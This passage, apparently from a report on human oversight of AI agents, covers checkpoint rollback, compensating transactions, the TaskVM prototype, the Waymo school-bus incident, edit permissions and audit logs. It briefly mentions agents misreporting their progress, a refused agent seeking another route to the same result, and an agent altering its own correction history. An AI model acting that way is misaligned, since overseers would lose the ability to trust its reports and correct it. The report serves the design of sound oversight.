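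Many services can ignore a repeated request, but an agent restored from a checkpoint may word the request slightly differently the second time. The service then treats it as new. Restoring a checkpoint can also bring back permission that the agent has already used. If someone approved a single purchase, a checkpoint from before the purchase still contains the unused approval. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* describes a system called ACRFence that logs irreversible effects and consults the log when it restores a checkpoint. ACRFence protects only against effects that somebody has identified as irreversible.

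### Reversible, compensatable and irreversible actions

How much an overseer can repair depends on the kind of action the agent took. *Task-State Governance* (Yang, Pu and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three classes of action.

| Class | What the overseer can do afterwards | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Reversible | Restore the earlier state completely through the application's ordinary controls | Untick a box on a form that the agent hasn't submitted |
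| Compensatable | Offset a lasting effect with a later action | Send a cancellation after a mistaken notification |
| Irreversible | Nothing that restores what was lost | Deletion of an account's archives |

An action can change class. The ticked box is reversible only until the agent submits the form. The right class is also not always obvious. Yang and colleagues define a mistaken notification as compensatable, but in their user study they treated a sent chat message about a rescheduled meeting as irreversible. Both labels are defensible, since a correction can stop people from turning up at the wrong time, but they may already have read the first message. Tallam has a separate class for partially compensable actions, which may fit such messages better.

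The classes also don't measure harm. *Can You Undo It?*, which uses five of them, notes that a compensable action can hurt people before anyone compensates for it. A system should therefore decide separately how dangerous an action is and whether the agent may take it.

The classification is most useful before the action happens. Tallam's design requires explicit authorization for any non-compensable action. A system can also hold outgoing actions in a buffer until they have been checked. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* credits this with reducing irreversible mistakes. An email in the buffer is still pending, so the overseer can rewrite it like any other part of the data context.

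### Sagas

Gray called corrections of this kind, such as a second payment to someone who was underpaid, "compensating transactions". He compared them to the corrections made by accountants, who never alter the books but add a new entry to correct a mistake. In *SAGAS*, Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987) turned the idea into a method for long tasks.

A database transaction normally happens completely or not at all, and to ensure this the database usually locks the records involved until the transaction ends. That works well for a transaction lasting milliseconds. One that pauses for a customer's input could hold its locks for hours while everyone else waits. Garcia-Molina and Salem proposed splitting such a task into smaller transactions, $T_1, \dots, T_n$, each of which releases its records as soon as it finishes. They called the whole a *saga*. Each step that might need undoing has a compensating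 transaction, $C_i$, and the system guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

$$T_1, T_2, \dots, T_n \qquad \text{or} \qquad T_1, \dots, T_j,\; C_j, \dots, C_2, C_1$$

Either the task finishes, or the system compensates for the completed steps in reverse order. The drawback of releasing the records is that other people can read and change them in the meantime.

Compensating for an action is different from restoring an old value. Suppose a flight has 40 reservations, an agent books one more seat, and five other customers then book one each, which makes 46. Compensating for the agent's booking means subtracting one, which leaves 45. Restoring the saved count of 40 would also remove the other five bookings from the count.

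A saga can also go back partway, to a saved state. If it saved its state after $T_1$ and failed after $T_2$, the system runs $C_2$ to compensate for $T_2$ and then tries $T_2$ again. Forking an agent's task from a checkpoint likewise requires compensating for actions taken after it. If the order for 10,800 went out after the chosen checkpoint, somebody has to cancel it before the agent places another.

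Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledged that some actions, such as firing a missile, may have no compensation. They suggested following a mistaken letter with a second one explaining the problem, and a mistaken check with a message telling the bank to stop payment. If the compensating transaction $C_2$ contains a programming error, the system can neither complete the saga nor back out of it. One of their solutions was to have a programmer correct the faulty transaction so that the saga can continue. They called this practical but "definitely not an elegant solution". The saga holds no locks during the repair, so the programmer can take as long as necessary without delaying anyone else.

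*SagaLLM* (2025) applies sagas to planning with language models. It works out each compensation from the saved inputs, outputs and reasoning of the original step, so a careless edit to these could make the compensation wrong. If an overseer has overwritten 10,800 with 1,080 in the only copy of the record, a refund request based on that record will be for the wrong amount. A fork avoids this by keeping the original. *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (2026) criticizes SagaLLM for relying on model prompts in parts of this process, since a model can invent details.

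Someone also has to know which actions need compensating. *Always-On Agents* (2026) recommends linking every external effect to the records that justified it, so that an overseer who finds a wrong price can list the orders and messages that depended on that price. Such support is still rare, as only 27 of the 435 works the survey covers offer any rollback mechanism.

### How TaskVM tracks the outside world

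TaskVM, the prototype that Yang and colleagues built, lets a person edit the result they want instead of the agent's steps. It works with agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. For each task it keeps three sets of facts. The *desired state* holds the values the agent should bring about, the *preserved state* holds the facts it must leave alone, and the *observed state* holds what the applications currently show. A task counts as valid only if the observed state satisfies both of the others:

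$$\text{Valid} \iff (S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{desired}}) \land (S_{\text{observed}} \models S_{\text{preserved}})$$

The symbol $\models$ means "satisfies". In the paper's main example, an agent has to postpone a project briefing by one day. It must update the calendar entry and the team announcement without changing a flight that is already booked. The task might look like this halfway through, with invented dates.

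| Fact | Desired | Preserved | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Briefing in the calendar | Thursday | | Thursday |
| Date in the team announcement | Thursday | | Wednesday |
| Flight | | Friday, 9:00 | Friday, 9:00 |

The task isn't valid yet, because the announcement still gives Wednesday as the date. It would also be invalid if both dates were right but the agent had moved the flight. Editing the desired column does not record any change in the world, and the desired and observed values stay side by side until a new observation shows that they match.

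Suppose a collaborator asks for Monday instead. The overseer pauses the task and changes the desired date. TaskVM numbers each stretch of work between such edits, and this edit raises the number from 1 to 2. If the agent was still preparing to write "Thursday" in the announcement, that action carries the number 1, and TaskVM discards it before it reaches the application. This check can't stop an action the agent has already dispatched. If the announcement with the Thursday date has gone out, the remaining option is to correct it.

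TaskVM doesn't rely on the agent's report that a task is complete, which is sensible because agents often misreport their progress. A separate *verifier* examines new screenshots without access to the agent's reasoning. It looks for evidence that the requested change took place, so that a value that was already there doesn't count as the agent's work. It also checks that the preserved facts look the same as before. If a colleague changes a shared record in the meantime, TaskVM marks the conflict and lets the user choose which value to keep.

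When a user asks for a rollback, TaskVM lists compensating actions based on the steps it has carried out. A preview shows which effects TaskVM can undo and which will remain, and the interface locks irreversible items.

In the experiments, the verifier ran on the same model as the agent, GPT-5.6 Sol, and Yang and colleagues concede that the two could make the same mistake. The verifier can check only facts that someone has listed and that appear on the screen, so it would not protect an unlisted hotel reservation. It also can't confirm from a new date on a booking page that the airline has processed a refund.

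### Results on the TaskVM benchmark

Yang and colleagues compared TaskVM with two simpler agents on 36 tasks in simulated applications. One, the direct agent, acted on screenshots and received changes as chat messages. The other, the planning agent, wrote a plan first. All three used GPT-5.6 Sol. An agent earned a strict pass on a task if it met every check that applied.

| | TaskVM | Direct agent | Planning agent |
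|---|---|---|---|
| Strict passes | 21 of 36 | 18 of 36 | 17 of 36 |
| Average share of checks passed | 87.0% | 76.1% | 73.7% |
| Earlier state restored on request, where applicable | 4 of 6 | 0 of 3 | 0 of 5 |
| Total running time | 19,960 s | 9,010 s | 6,695 s |

TaskVM took about 2.2 times as long as the direct agent, for three more strict passes. The results for individual tasks show how little that lead means. TaskVM alone passed six tasks and the direct agent alone passed three, while on the other 27 they had the same result. If each of the nine tasks on which they differed were equally likely to favor either system, a split at least this uneven would occur about half the time:

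$$p = 2 \times \frac{\binom{9}{6} + \binom{9}{7} + \binom{9}{8} + \binom{9}{9}}{2^9} = 2 \times \frac{84 + 36 + 9 + 1}{512} \approx 0.51$$

Even this treats the tasks as independent, but they came in groups of three variants. Five of TaskVM's six wins came from two groups, one with steps in a fixed order and one where the interface changed during the task.

A second run, in which the agents also received written procedures, doesn't strengthen the case. TaskVM produced complete measurements for only 23 of the 36 tasks. A looser measure covered 35 tasks, but it showed only that TaskVM was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the direct agent. The result was inconclusive at the stricter margins of 5 and 7.5 points.

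The simpler agents had no restore command, so their zeros on restoration mainly reflect a missing feature rather than a lack of skill. TaskVM's success rate of four out of six is modest, and it counts only whether the earlier state came back. TaskVM passed every check in one of the three tasks built around a rollback. None of the three systems strictly passed any of the three tasks involving an irreversible action. In a separate set of 18 difficult tests during development, TaskVM's only failure was a rollback blocked by a timing fault.

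The benchmark also favors TaskVM because the researchers derived the task groups from TaskVM's design. *UndoBench* (2026) could provide a more independent test. It measures recovery separately from general competence by introducing faults at different points before and after an agent changes an external system.

### What 37 users thought of it

The larger user study tested whether TaskVM changes how people feel about supervising an agent. Each of 37 participants used TaskVM for some tasks and a chat interface for others, in balanced order. Both interfaces replayed the same recorded runs, with the same errors at the same moments, instead of running a live agent. If a participant did something the script didn't cover, the operator steered them back to it.

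Because the study held execution outcomes constant, it couldn't show that TaskVM produces better results. The differences in ratings reflect perceived control and trust.

| Measure | TaskVM | Chat interface | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control over recovery (1–7) | 5.56 | 4.63 | 0.005 |
| Trust (1–7) | 5.54 | 4.36 | 0.003 |
| Satisfaction with support (1–7) | 5.66 | 4.95 | 0.02 |
| Usability (0–100) | 70.7 | 60.1 | 0.09 |
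| Workload (0–100, lower is better) | 29.8 | 39.1 | 0.09 |
| Correct interventions by the end of the task | 18 of 35 | 18 of 35 | 1.0 |

The gains in perceived control and trust are substantial, at about a point on a seven-point scale, and are unlikely to be due to chance. But participants intervened correctly no more often with TaskVM than with chat. Greater trust is an improvement only if it is warranted, and a lead of three tasks out of 36 is weak evidence that it is.

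Eighteen participants succeeded only with TaskVM, eighteen only with chat, one with neither and nobody with both. If success with one interface were unrelated to success with the other, about nine people should have succeeded with both, and the probability of nobody doing so would be roughly one in a billion. Yang and colleagues attribute the pattern to individual behavior, but people who are good at intervening would tend to succeed with both interfaces. Something in the study's design, perhaps which task each person received under which interface, probably determined who could succeed. The equal success rates are therefore weak evidence about whether either interface helps people make better edits.

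TaskVM may have helped participants understand what had happened. They answered all the questions about the state of a task correctly 57% of the time with TaskVM and 45% with chat, and were about 70% confident in both cases. But only eight people answered such questions with both interfaces, too few to confirm a difference.

Eleven participants used the rollback control a total of 17 times in TaskVM, compared with two participants and four uses in chat. Thirteen of the 17 uses came in tasks where the script included no request to undo anything. This is good evidence that people want to be able to roll back, but not that rollback works, because the runs were recordings.

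Fourteen of the participants returned to try TaskVM with a live agent on tasks of their own. They rated their workload at 15.5 out of 100 on average, compared with 25.2 for TaskVM and 49.9 for chat in the first study. The lower score may partly reflect their choice of tasks and extra practice, and this session had no chat interface for comparison. The returning participants had also benefited more from TaskVM in the first study than those who didn't return, who had rated their workload about the same with TaskVM and chat. Four of the fourteen had trouble with the agent itself, such as repeated actions and endless retries.

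One participant, who had the agent send a series of chat messages, asked for an automatic checkpoint at every step "so I can roll back at any time". Such checkpoints would let the agent return to the point before it sent a given message, but the recipient would still have the message.

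## Human mistakes, authority to edit, and records

An overseer who types the wrong thing into a paused task can turn a safe stop into a dangerous action. This happened in Austin, Texas, on January 12, 2026, when an overseer got one word wrong.

### The school bus in Austin

*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) is the US National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account of an incident that the board is still investigating. At about 7:55 a.m., a school bus stopped to pick up children, with its red lights flashing and its two stop arms extended. An empty Waymo self-driving car coming the other way stopped, as Texas law requires. The car sent Waymo's remote assistance staff the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" A remote assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop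 arms were still out, but there was no crash.

Five other vehicles also passed the stopped bus, four of them before the remote assistant replied. The Waymo car was the first to stop, so until then it had done better than the traffic around it.

A month earlier, Waymo had recalled its software over a different fault with a similar result. Waymo explained in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), that a car waiting for a school bus could drive on if its software classified the car as being in the bus's way. This fault did not involve a human reply. Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles by November 17, 2025, eight weeks before the Austin case.

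More incidents followed, including one on March 25 that the NTSB added to its investigation, according to Talk1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus*. Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports that NHTSA has since opened a query into whether the recall fixed the problem, because most of the violations came after the update. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and received no citations since March.

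None of this explains why the remote assistant answered "No". The NTSB has not announced a probable cause. In the post *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents*, Koopman, an engineer who specializes in self-driving car safety, expected the final report to take 12 to 24 months. Until it is published, any account of the human side of the error is partly guesswork.

### One answer, and how much it decided

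The remote assistant answered a question rather than editing data freely, and the car's software determined which value to request and where the reply would go. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) describes questions and answers as the main way cars and remote assistants communicate, though an assistant can also request a particular lane or propose a path for the car to consider.

Waymo presents all of this as advice, and says in *Advice, not control* (2026) that the driving software can use or reject whatever the remote assistant sends. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers*, Koopman objects to the company's description of the assistant's information as just "one additional input". He points out that an accelerator pedal has also been just one computer input among many for decades. He considers a person to be driving if they tell a car the color of a traffic light and the car acts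 on it.

The Austin case supports Koopman's view, at least for that reply. The car had stopped, and it set off after receiving the reply "No". It's possible that the software weighed the reply against its own evidence and would have moved anyway, but nothing the NTSB has published suggests this.

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey based on letters from seven self-driving vehicle companies, draws a similar conclusion. Every company claimed that its software would ignore dangerous advice, but the report says the Austin case casts doubt on that. It also raises the possibility that the assistant lacked a US driver's license or saw outdated images because of a slow connection. Both explanations look weak. Waymo's staff without US licenses work overseas, and this assistant was in Michigan. Waymo gives a median one-way delay of about 150 milliseconds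 for its US centers, and even a delay several times longer should not have mattered much, because the stop arms were still out when the car drove off.

### What the yes-or-no prompt hid

The prompt combined two questions: whether the vehicle was a school bus, and whether its signals were active. "No" could therefore mean that it was some other kind of bus, that it was a school bus with its signals off, or only that the assistant couldn't see any signals. The car needed to treat these cases differently. In the last case, it should have stayed where it was.

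The wording also left out what the answer was for. "May the car drive past this bus now?" would have led to a more careful look than a question that reads like a picture-labeling task. The prompt also omitted what the car had already detected, although something had made the car stop.

Waymo says its assistants can watch live camera feeds, see a 3D picture of what the car perceives and rewind the video, so this assistant may well have been able to find the right answer. A better prompt would have guided them to it with separate questions about whether any red lights were flashing and whether a stop arm was out, each allowing "can't tell" as an answer.

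Better wording reduces mistakes but doesn't catch the ones that remain. For that, the software has to compare the human's answer with its other evidence instead of simply storing it. Suppose the car's sensors put the chance that the signals are active at 90%, and the assistant answers such questions correctly 98% of the time, whichever answer is right. These numbers are invented. By Bayes' rule, the chance that the signals are active after the assistant has said "No" is

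$$P(\text{active} \mid \text{“No”}) = \frac{0.9 \times 0.02}{0.9 \times 0.02 + 0.1 \times 0.98} \approx 0.16$$

If the software is 90% confident that the bus is loading children and a human who is right 98% of the time says "No", there is still about a one in six chance that the bus is loading children. If the software replaces its 90% estimate with the human's "No", it discards the evidence that would have exposed a mistake. A second "No" from someone who looked independently would lower the chance to about 0.4%.

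A wrong "No" could kill a child, while a wrong "Yes" keeps an empty car waiting a little longer. It would therefore be reasonable to accept "Yes" from one person but ask for corroboration of "No".

The simplest check is for the car to scan the bus again just before moving. The stop arms were still out, and Waymo's recall report describes cars stopping for buses with extended stop arms, so the software can presumably detect them at least some of the time. This check also catches an answer that was right when the assistant gave it but is now out of date, for instance because the driver switched on the signals a second later. If the car still detects a stop arm, it can stay stopped and send the question to another person.

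These checks can also prevent a human from correcting the car's mistakes. A car requests help partly because its sensors may be wrong, so there is little point in requesting it if the sensor readings always override the human. The car might wait indefinitely behind a broken-down bus with a jammed stop arm. When the human and the sensors disagree like this, consulting a second person is more useful than a rule that always favors one over the other.

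### Why overseers make mistakes

Overseers often have little time. Waymo says it has about 70 remote assistants on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or roughly one for every 43. Whether that is too few depends on how often the cars request help, which all seven companies asked by Senator Markey's office refused to disclose. Demand can also rise suddenly, as it did during a power cut in December 2025, when Waymo's cars sent far more requests than usual to confirm that they could cross intersections with dark traffic lights, and replies slowed.

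Another cause of mistakes is not knowing what the system has been doing. A person who watches a reliable system for hours has nothing to do for most of that time and may stop following it, so they have to catch up when they are needed. Waymo's assistants don't monitor the cars continuously, so they start each request without any background. Rewinding the video gives them some of it but takes time. An overseer who opens a long agent task for the first time is in the same position. Participants in the AGDebugger study spent about 10 minutes reading before they tried an edit, which would be too long if a car were blocking a lane.

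People also tend to rely on a machine's output more than it deserves, which is called *automation bias*. In Anthropic's experiment with permission prompts, testers approved about 83% of the dangerous commands even at the start of a session, which suggests how strong this bias can be. However, some testers may not have recognized the danger, and people with their own files at stake might have been more careful, so the figure may reflect ignorance and indifference as well as deference.

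Automation bias doesn't obviously explain the Austin case, though. The car had stopped for the bus, so an assistant who deferred to the car would have been inclined to answer "Yes". The assistant may have taken the question itself as a sign of a false alarm, particularly if most such questions turn out to be false alarms. The four vehicles that had already driven past could have given the same impression. It's also possible that the assistant relied on the car to reject a bad answer while the car relied on the assistant to give a good one, so neither checked the answer.

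Overseers who edit data may trust their own repair too much, a risk they don't face when they only approve. Once they find one wrong value, they have an explanation for why the task stopped and less reason to look for another. A buyer who corrects a price from 900 to 90, for example, may not notice that the quantity is also wrong.

### Who may change what

If a single permission covers every edit to a task, a person allowed to fix a typing error can also raise a spending limit. It's better to separate at least four rights. Here is how they might apply to the invented order for 12 parts.

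| Right | Example | Who could hold it | Second person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the data | See the price and the drafted order | Staff who handle the task | No |
| Correct a value | Change the price from 900 to 90 | Someone who can check the price with the supplier | Usually not |
| Change the goal | Order 20 units instead of 12 | Whoever needs the parts | Yes |
| Lift a limit | Raise the limit from 5,000 to 11,000 | Whoever is responsible for the budget | Yes |

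The last two need a second person because an error in them is harder to catch later in the task. If the buyer mistakenly enters 9,000 as the price, the total goes over the limit and the task stops again, but if the buyer mistakenly raises the limit, nothing is left to stop the order. A mistaken change to the goal causes a similar problem, since every later check will measure the agent's work against the wrong goal.

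Making a limit stricter or stopping the task should never require a second person. A needless stop usually wastes some time, and someone who sees an agent about to do damage shouldn't have to find a colleague first.

Adding a second reviewer helps less than it seems to. Suppose two reviewers each refuse 17% of dangerous commands, as Anthropic's testers did early in a session, and their mistakes are independent. The chance that at least one refuses a given dangerous command is $1 - 0.83^2 \approx 31\%$. If both are as tired as the testers were after fifty prompts, when they refused only about 5%, the chance falls to $1 - 0.95^2 \approx 10\%$. In practice it would probably be lower, because people tend to miss the same things and each reviewer may assume the other has looked properly. The second reviewer helps most if they see few requests, check the evidence themselves and form a view before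 reading their colleague's reasons. This is a good reason to reserve the second check for goals and limits instead of requiring it for every corrected value.

Koopman's point about the accelerator pedal exposes a weakness in this scheme. In Austin, the assistant only supplied a value, which the table treats as low risk. But that value removed the car's reason for staying where it was, so the assistant in effect lifted a limit. The right to correct a value should therefore depend on what the value controls. Software can often check this by computing the next step with the old value and with the new one, without carrying out either step. If the edit changes the next step from waiting to something risky, the system should treat it like a lifted limit and ask for a second person.

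This rule would catch the "No" in Austin, but it would also catch the buyer's correct change from 900 to 90 if the task then went straight on to send the order. A company would therefore have to decide how large an order must be to count as risky. If it sets the threshold too low, the second person ends up approving everything.

### Privacy and the right to read

An overseer can harm people's privacy just by reading the data, even without changing it. An agent's message history may contain customers' addresses, medical details or passwords that are irrelevant to the fault. Remote assistants who watch a car's cameras see whoever is on the street, including children getting on a bus. According to Markey's report, overseas staff may work under foreign laws instead of US data protection rules.

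Showing overseers only what they need is the obvious precaution, but it can bring back context tunneling, the narrow view of a case that van der Aalst and colleagues blamed for errors. For example, an overseer can't notice that a customer's address is wrong if the address is hidden.

A sensible compromise is to show everything the next step depends on, hide personal details by default, and let the overseer reveal a detail by giving a reason. The system records each time someone does so. Passwords and access keys can stay hidden, because an overseer can replace one that doesn't work without reading the old one.

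### What an edit record should contain

After an accident or a disputed payment, someone has to work out who changed what. Here is an invented example of a record for the corrected price.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Who | The buyer on duty, under her own login |
| When | Edited at 14:10, resumed at 14:12 |
| Old value | price = 900 |
| New value | price = 90 |
| Reason | Supplier's page shows 90 (screenshot attached) |
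| Checkpoint resumed | The one saved just after read_price |

The old value makes it possible to reverse the edit and to work out a refund if the agent has already paid. The time shows whether the edit came before or after an action it was meant to prevent. If the first field contains a shared login such as "operator", nobody can tell who made the edit or ask them what they had seen.

Designers are probably most likely to forget to record the checkpoint from which the task resumed. Depending on that checkpoint, the same correction could produce the right order or let the old one go out unchecked. Both cases have the same old and new values, so a reviewer can't tell a good repair from a bad one if the record omits the checkpoint.

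The reason recorded for an edit should name the evidence the overseer relied on, so that a colleague can check the same source. An entry such as "fixed price" is of little use on its own. Having to name the evidence also gives the overseer a last chance to notice that they have none.

LangGraph already provides part of such a record. Comparing an edited checkpoint with the original shows the old and new values, but not why someone made the change.

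When the overseer answers a question, the record should also include the question exactly as it appeared on the screen. The NTSB could quote the prompt and the reply in the Austin case, which makes it possible to discuss the wording. To explain the "No", investigators would also want to know which camera views the assistant opened, how many seconds passed before the reply, and the car's level of confidence that the signals were active. That confidence level serves as the old value in the record, because the reply overrode the car's own estimate.

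The record belongs outside the data context, in a store where people and programs can add entries but not change them. Otherwise an agent with access to its own files could alter the history of its corrections, and so could an overseer who wanted to hide a mistake.

Permanent records conflict with privacy when an overseer deletes personal data from a task, because the record of the deletion keeps the old value. The system can keep such values in a separate store with tighter access and a fixed deletion date. Storing only a hash gives weak protection to values such as phone numbers, because someone can hash every possible number and find the match.

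Good records would also show how often overseers get things wrong. The public knows of one wrong "No" in Austin but not how many such questions Waymo's assistants answer, so it can't estimate how often they make this mistake. A company that logs its edits and checks a random sample of them could estimate its own error rate.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* systems, a category that includes AI used in employment, credit assessment and law enforcement. The rules on oversight are in the European Commission's *Article 14*. A provider must supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, as appropriate and proportionate:

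- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation, or stop it safely with a button or something similar

Article 14 does not mention editing the data a system is working from. Its phrase "intervene in the operation" is broad enough to include editing, and a provider could comply by offering an editing screen. But a system that only lets people reject its output and stop it would arguably comply too. With such a system, the operator in the opening example could cancel the halted order but not remove the quotation marks around 99.

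Article 14's only requirement on automation bias is that overseers be able to remain aware of it. An on-screen warning might satisfy this, and the Article sets no minimum for how many errors overseers must catch. Providers could test overseers by planting known errors and counting how many they find, much as Anthropic did with its dangerous commands.

The Article requires a second person only when a system identifies someone remotely from biometric data, such as their face. The organization using the system may not act on the result until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. EU or national lawmakers can waive this requirement for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum where they consider it disproportionate. The rule covers acting on a match rather than editing data, but any second check should be separate, because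 a second person adds little by simply following the first.

Article 12, on record-keeping, requires that high-risk systems can log events automatically. It doesn't require a record of edits with old values, new values and reasons, so a provider who wants one has to design it.

These requirements don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. According to the National Law Review, the Omnibus entered into force on July 27, 2026, and moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2, 2027. For high-risk AI built into products such as machinery or medical devices, the requirements apply from August 2, 2028, according to a summary of the final text by the leasing industry federation Leaseurope (2026).

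### Transfer of control in ISO/IEC TS 8200

ISO/IEC TS 8200:2024, a technical specification from the international standards bodies ISO/IEC (2024), comes closer to the subject of editing. It sets out a basic framework for the *controllability* of automated AI systems, for any organization that develops or uses them. It covers how well people can observe a system's state, how the system moves between states, the process and cost of transferring control, how to react to uncertainty during a transfer, and how to verify and validate all this. Unlike the AI Act, it is not a law.

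Transferring control takes time and effort, although an approval button makes it look instant and effortless. An overseer who takes over a paused task has to read the record, find the fault, make the change and hand the task back, and the situation can change at any point while they do this. Waymo maintains that control never passes to its remote assistants. On that view, the remote assistant in Austin only gave advice, and the car was responsible for checking the stop arms before it moved.

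## What such access adds to oversight

In Austin, a Waymo car drove past a school bus after a remote assistant gave it a wrong value. If the assistant could only have kept the car waiting, the worst possible mistake would have been a needless delay. Any power beyond refusal therefore adds risk, so it has to offer a benefit that refusal doesn't.

### Four benefits

With access to a blocked task, an overseer can prevent a harmful action, help finish the task correctly, find the cause of a fault, and establish who was responsible.

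To prevent an action, an overseer normally needs only to stop the agent, see the pending action and refuse it. An overseer who sees that an agent is about to order 12 parts for 10,800 can refuse the order without editing the price. But a refused agent may look for another way to get the same result, so the overseer has to end the task or correct whatever led the agent to attempt the action. Stopping can also do harm if the agent is halfway through a change, for instance if it has canceled customers' bookings in an old system but not yet entered them in the new one. Editing the task's data may then be the quickest way to reach a safe state.

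Refusal alone is never enough to finish the task correctly. The overseer also has to do something else, such as editing its data, restarting it, or doing the rest by hand.

Overseers find the cause of a fault mostly by reading the data. They can also test a suspected cause by editing. If repeated runs succeed with one value changed and fail without the change, that value probably mattered. Establishing responsibility requires a good record but no editing. Editing makes responsibility harder to establish, because an overseer who rewrites the data shares responsibility for what the agent does next.

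### Five premises

The case for editing as a way to both prevent harm and correct the task needs five things to be true of a faulty task:

1. The task stops before it does harm.
2. Its data show the fault.
3. The overseer notices the fault.
4. The edit expresses the right correction.
5. The agent acts on the edit.

Refusal needs only the first three.

Most stops catch only problems that a person or program has already detected, but a system can also stop before certain types of action. In the system described in *Magentic-UI* (2025), developers label each type of action in advance as always, possibly or never irreversible. Uploading a file always triggers a request for approval and scrolling never does, while a language model decides whether a button click needs one. This can stop a risky action even when nothing seems wrong, but it can't stop harm that builds up over several steps.

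The data may not show the fault, because the agent may have written its mistake into the record, as it did with the pizza order. The overseer can check the record against the external state. They may not need to find the cause, since an order at ten times the usual price looks wrong whatever produced it. That is enough to justify refusing the order, but correcting it requires knowing the right price.

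People can catch a visible fault only if they look. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports interviews that Microsoft researchers held in July and August 2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them also at Microsoft. Most never made a point of reading an agent's reasoning while it worked. When reviewing finished work, they relied on the agent's plan to tell them what it had done, accepted passing tests as proof that the code was right, skimmed, and trusted the agent on subjects they didn't know. The researchers regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations to the volume of work, and suggest that developers skipped live monitoring partly because they gave agents small, quick tasks. Pausing a task at a risky action gives people a specific reason to look, and some do look closely when it matters, such as one developer who reads and approves every line of code that will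 become part of a larger system.

An overseer who notices a fault may be unable to express the correction, though they can always refuse to let the agent proceed. *Plover* (Venkatesan, Wen and colleagues, 2026) is an interface for agents that operate ordinary applications through the screen. All six participants in an early study found marking a screenshot more precise than words for showing the agent where to act, but several weren't sure how a mark would affect the plan. Plover lets users revise only the remaining steps, so an overseer can plan around an early mistake but can't change the completed step. Four participants in the Magentic-UI user study wanted to change a completed step and rerun the task from there, which a system that can fork from a checkpoint allows.

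Finally, the agent may not act on the edit, a problem in both the AGDebugger study and the tests that interrupted models mid-reasoning. Two of the interviewed developers found it inefficient and unreliable to redirect an agent partway through a task. One reported stopping the agent, rewriting the prompt and starting again because, even with the right context, it "doesn't get back on track".

Agents have improved since those interviews, but they still handle some corrections better than others. In *DeskCraft* (2026), a benchmark of professional desktop work, Kimi K2.6 and GPT-5.4 did best when the user gave concrete feedback on what to revise, and worse when an interruption required a new plan. Correcting a price is therefore more likely to work than changing the goal. The overseer can check whether an edit worked by reading the agent's next action before it runs.

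### How much editing adds

Suppose the five premises hold with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8, 0.5, 0.9 and 0.7. These numbers are invented, and each applies only to tasks that have passed the earlier stages. Refusal here means ending the task.

$$P(\text{harm prevented by refusal}) = 0.6 \times 0.8 \times 0.5 = 0.24$$

$$P(\text{task completed correctly after an edit}) = 0.24 \times 0.9 \times 0.7 \approx 0.15$$

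Here is what would happen to 1,000 faulty tasks.

| Stage | Tasks remaining |
|---|---|
| Stops before harm | 600 |
| Data show the fault | 480 |
| Overseer notices it | 240 |
| Edit expresses the right correction | 216 |
| Agent acts on the edit | 151 |

An overseer who can only refuse prevents harm in 240 tasks but completes none of them. An overseer who can also edit completes 151 of those 240. Neither can intervene in the other 760 tasks, because they never stopped in time or nobody saw the fault. Editing therefore allows more tasks to be completed, but it doesn't prevent harm in any more tasks than refusal does.

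Better editing tools can't change this, because even if every edit were perfect and every agent obeyed, the overseer would complete 240 tasks and 760 would still go wrong. If the chance of noticing the fault rose from 0.5 to 0.75, the overseer would complete almost as many tasks (227), and refusal would prevent harm in 360 tasks instead of 240. A team with limited time would therefore do better to improve what overseers see than to improve the editing tools.

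Each probability takes the earlier stages into account, so multiplying them doesn't assume that the stages are independent. For the same reason, multiplying results from separate studies wouldn't give a real success rate, because those studies used different tasks and people. The example treats refusal and editing as equally demanding up to the third stage, but refusal probably prevents more than 24%, since an overseer can refuse an action that merely looks suspicious.

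### When an edit fails

In 89 of the 1,000 tasks, the overseer notices the fault but the edit doesn't work. In 24 of them the correction is wrong, and in 65 the agent doesn't act on it. Refusal would have prevented the harm in all 89. If each of these tasks resumes and causes the harm, an overseer who always edits prevents harm in 151 tasks, compared with 240 for one who always refuses.

Whether to edit depends on the stakes. Let $V$ be the value of finishing the task, $H$ the cost of the harm, and $h$ the share of failed edits that lead to the harm. Once the overseer has noticed the fault, an edit works with probability 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. If refusing counts as zero, editing is better on average when

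$$0.63\,V > 0.37\,h\,H, \qquad \text{or roughly} \qquad \frac{H}{V} < \frac{1.7}{h}$$

If every failed edit does harm ($h = 1$), editing makes sense only if the harm costs less than 1.7 times what completion is worth. Suppose getting the 12 parts on time is worth 500 to the company. If the old order were sent, the company would overpay by 10,800 − 1,080 = 9,720, more than 19 times as much, so the overseer should refuse. Editing becomes the better choice if a second check, before the order goes out, catches more than about 91% of failed edits. That rate is realistic here because the overseer only has to read the total on the new draft. For an action that is harder to check, refusal may remain the better choice.

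A correction can also spoil a task that would otherwise have succeeded. *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite* (2026) compared agents with and without added guidance on 165 web tasks. Outcomes differed on 34 tasks, of which 20 succeeded only with guidance and 14 only without it. The net gain of six does not show how many tasks the guidance may have harmed. On the 20 gained tasks, the average number of actions fell from 15.0 to 8.9, but a poor guide could also lead an agent to the wrong result in few actions, such as setting a report's dates without running the report. Some of the 34 differences were probably due to chance, and the study tested guidance text rather than a human's edit of a paused task.

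### Refusing, restarting or taking over

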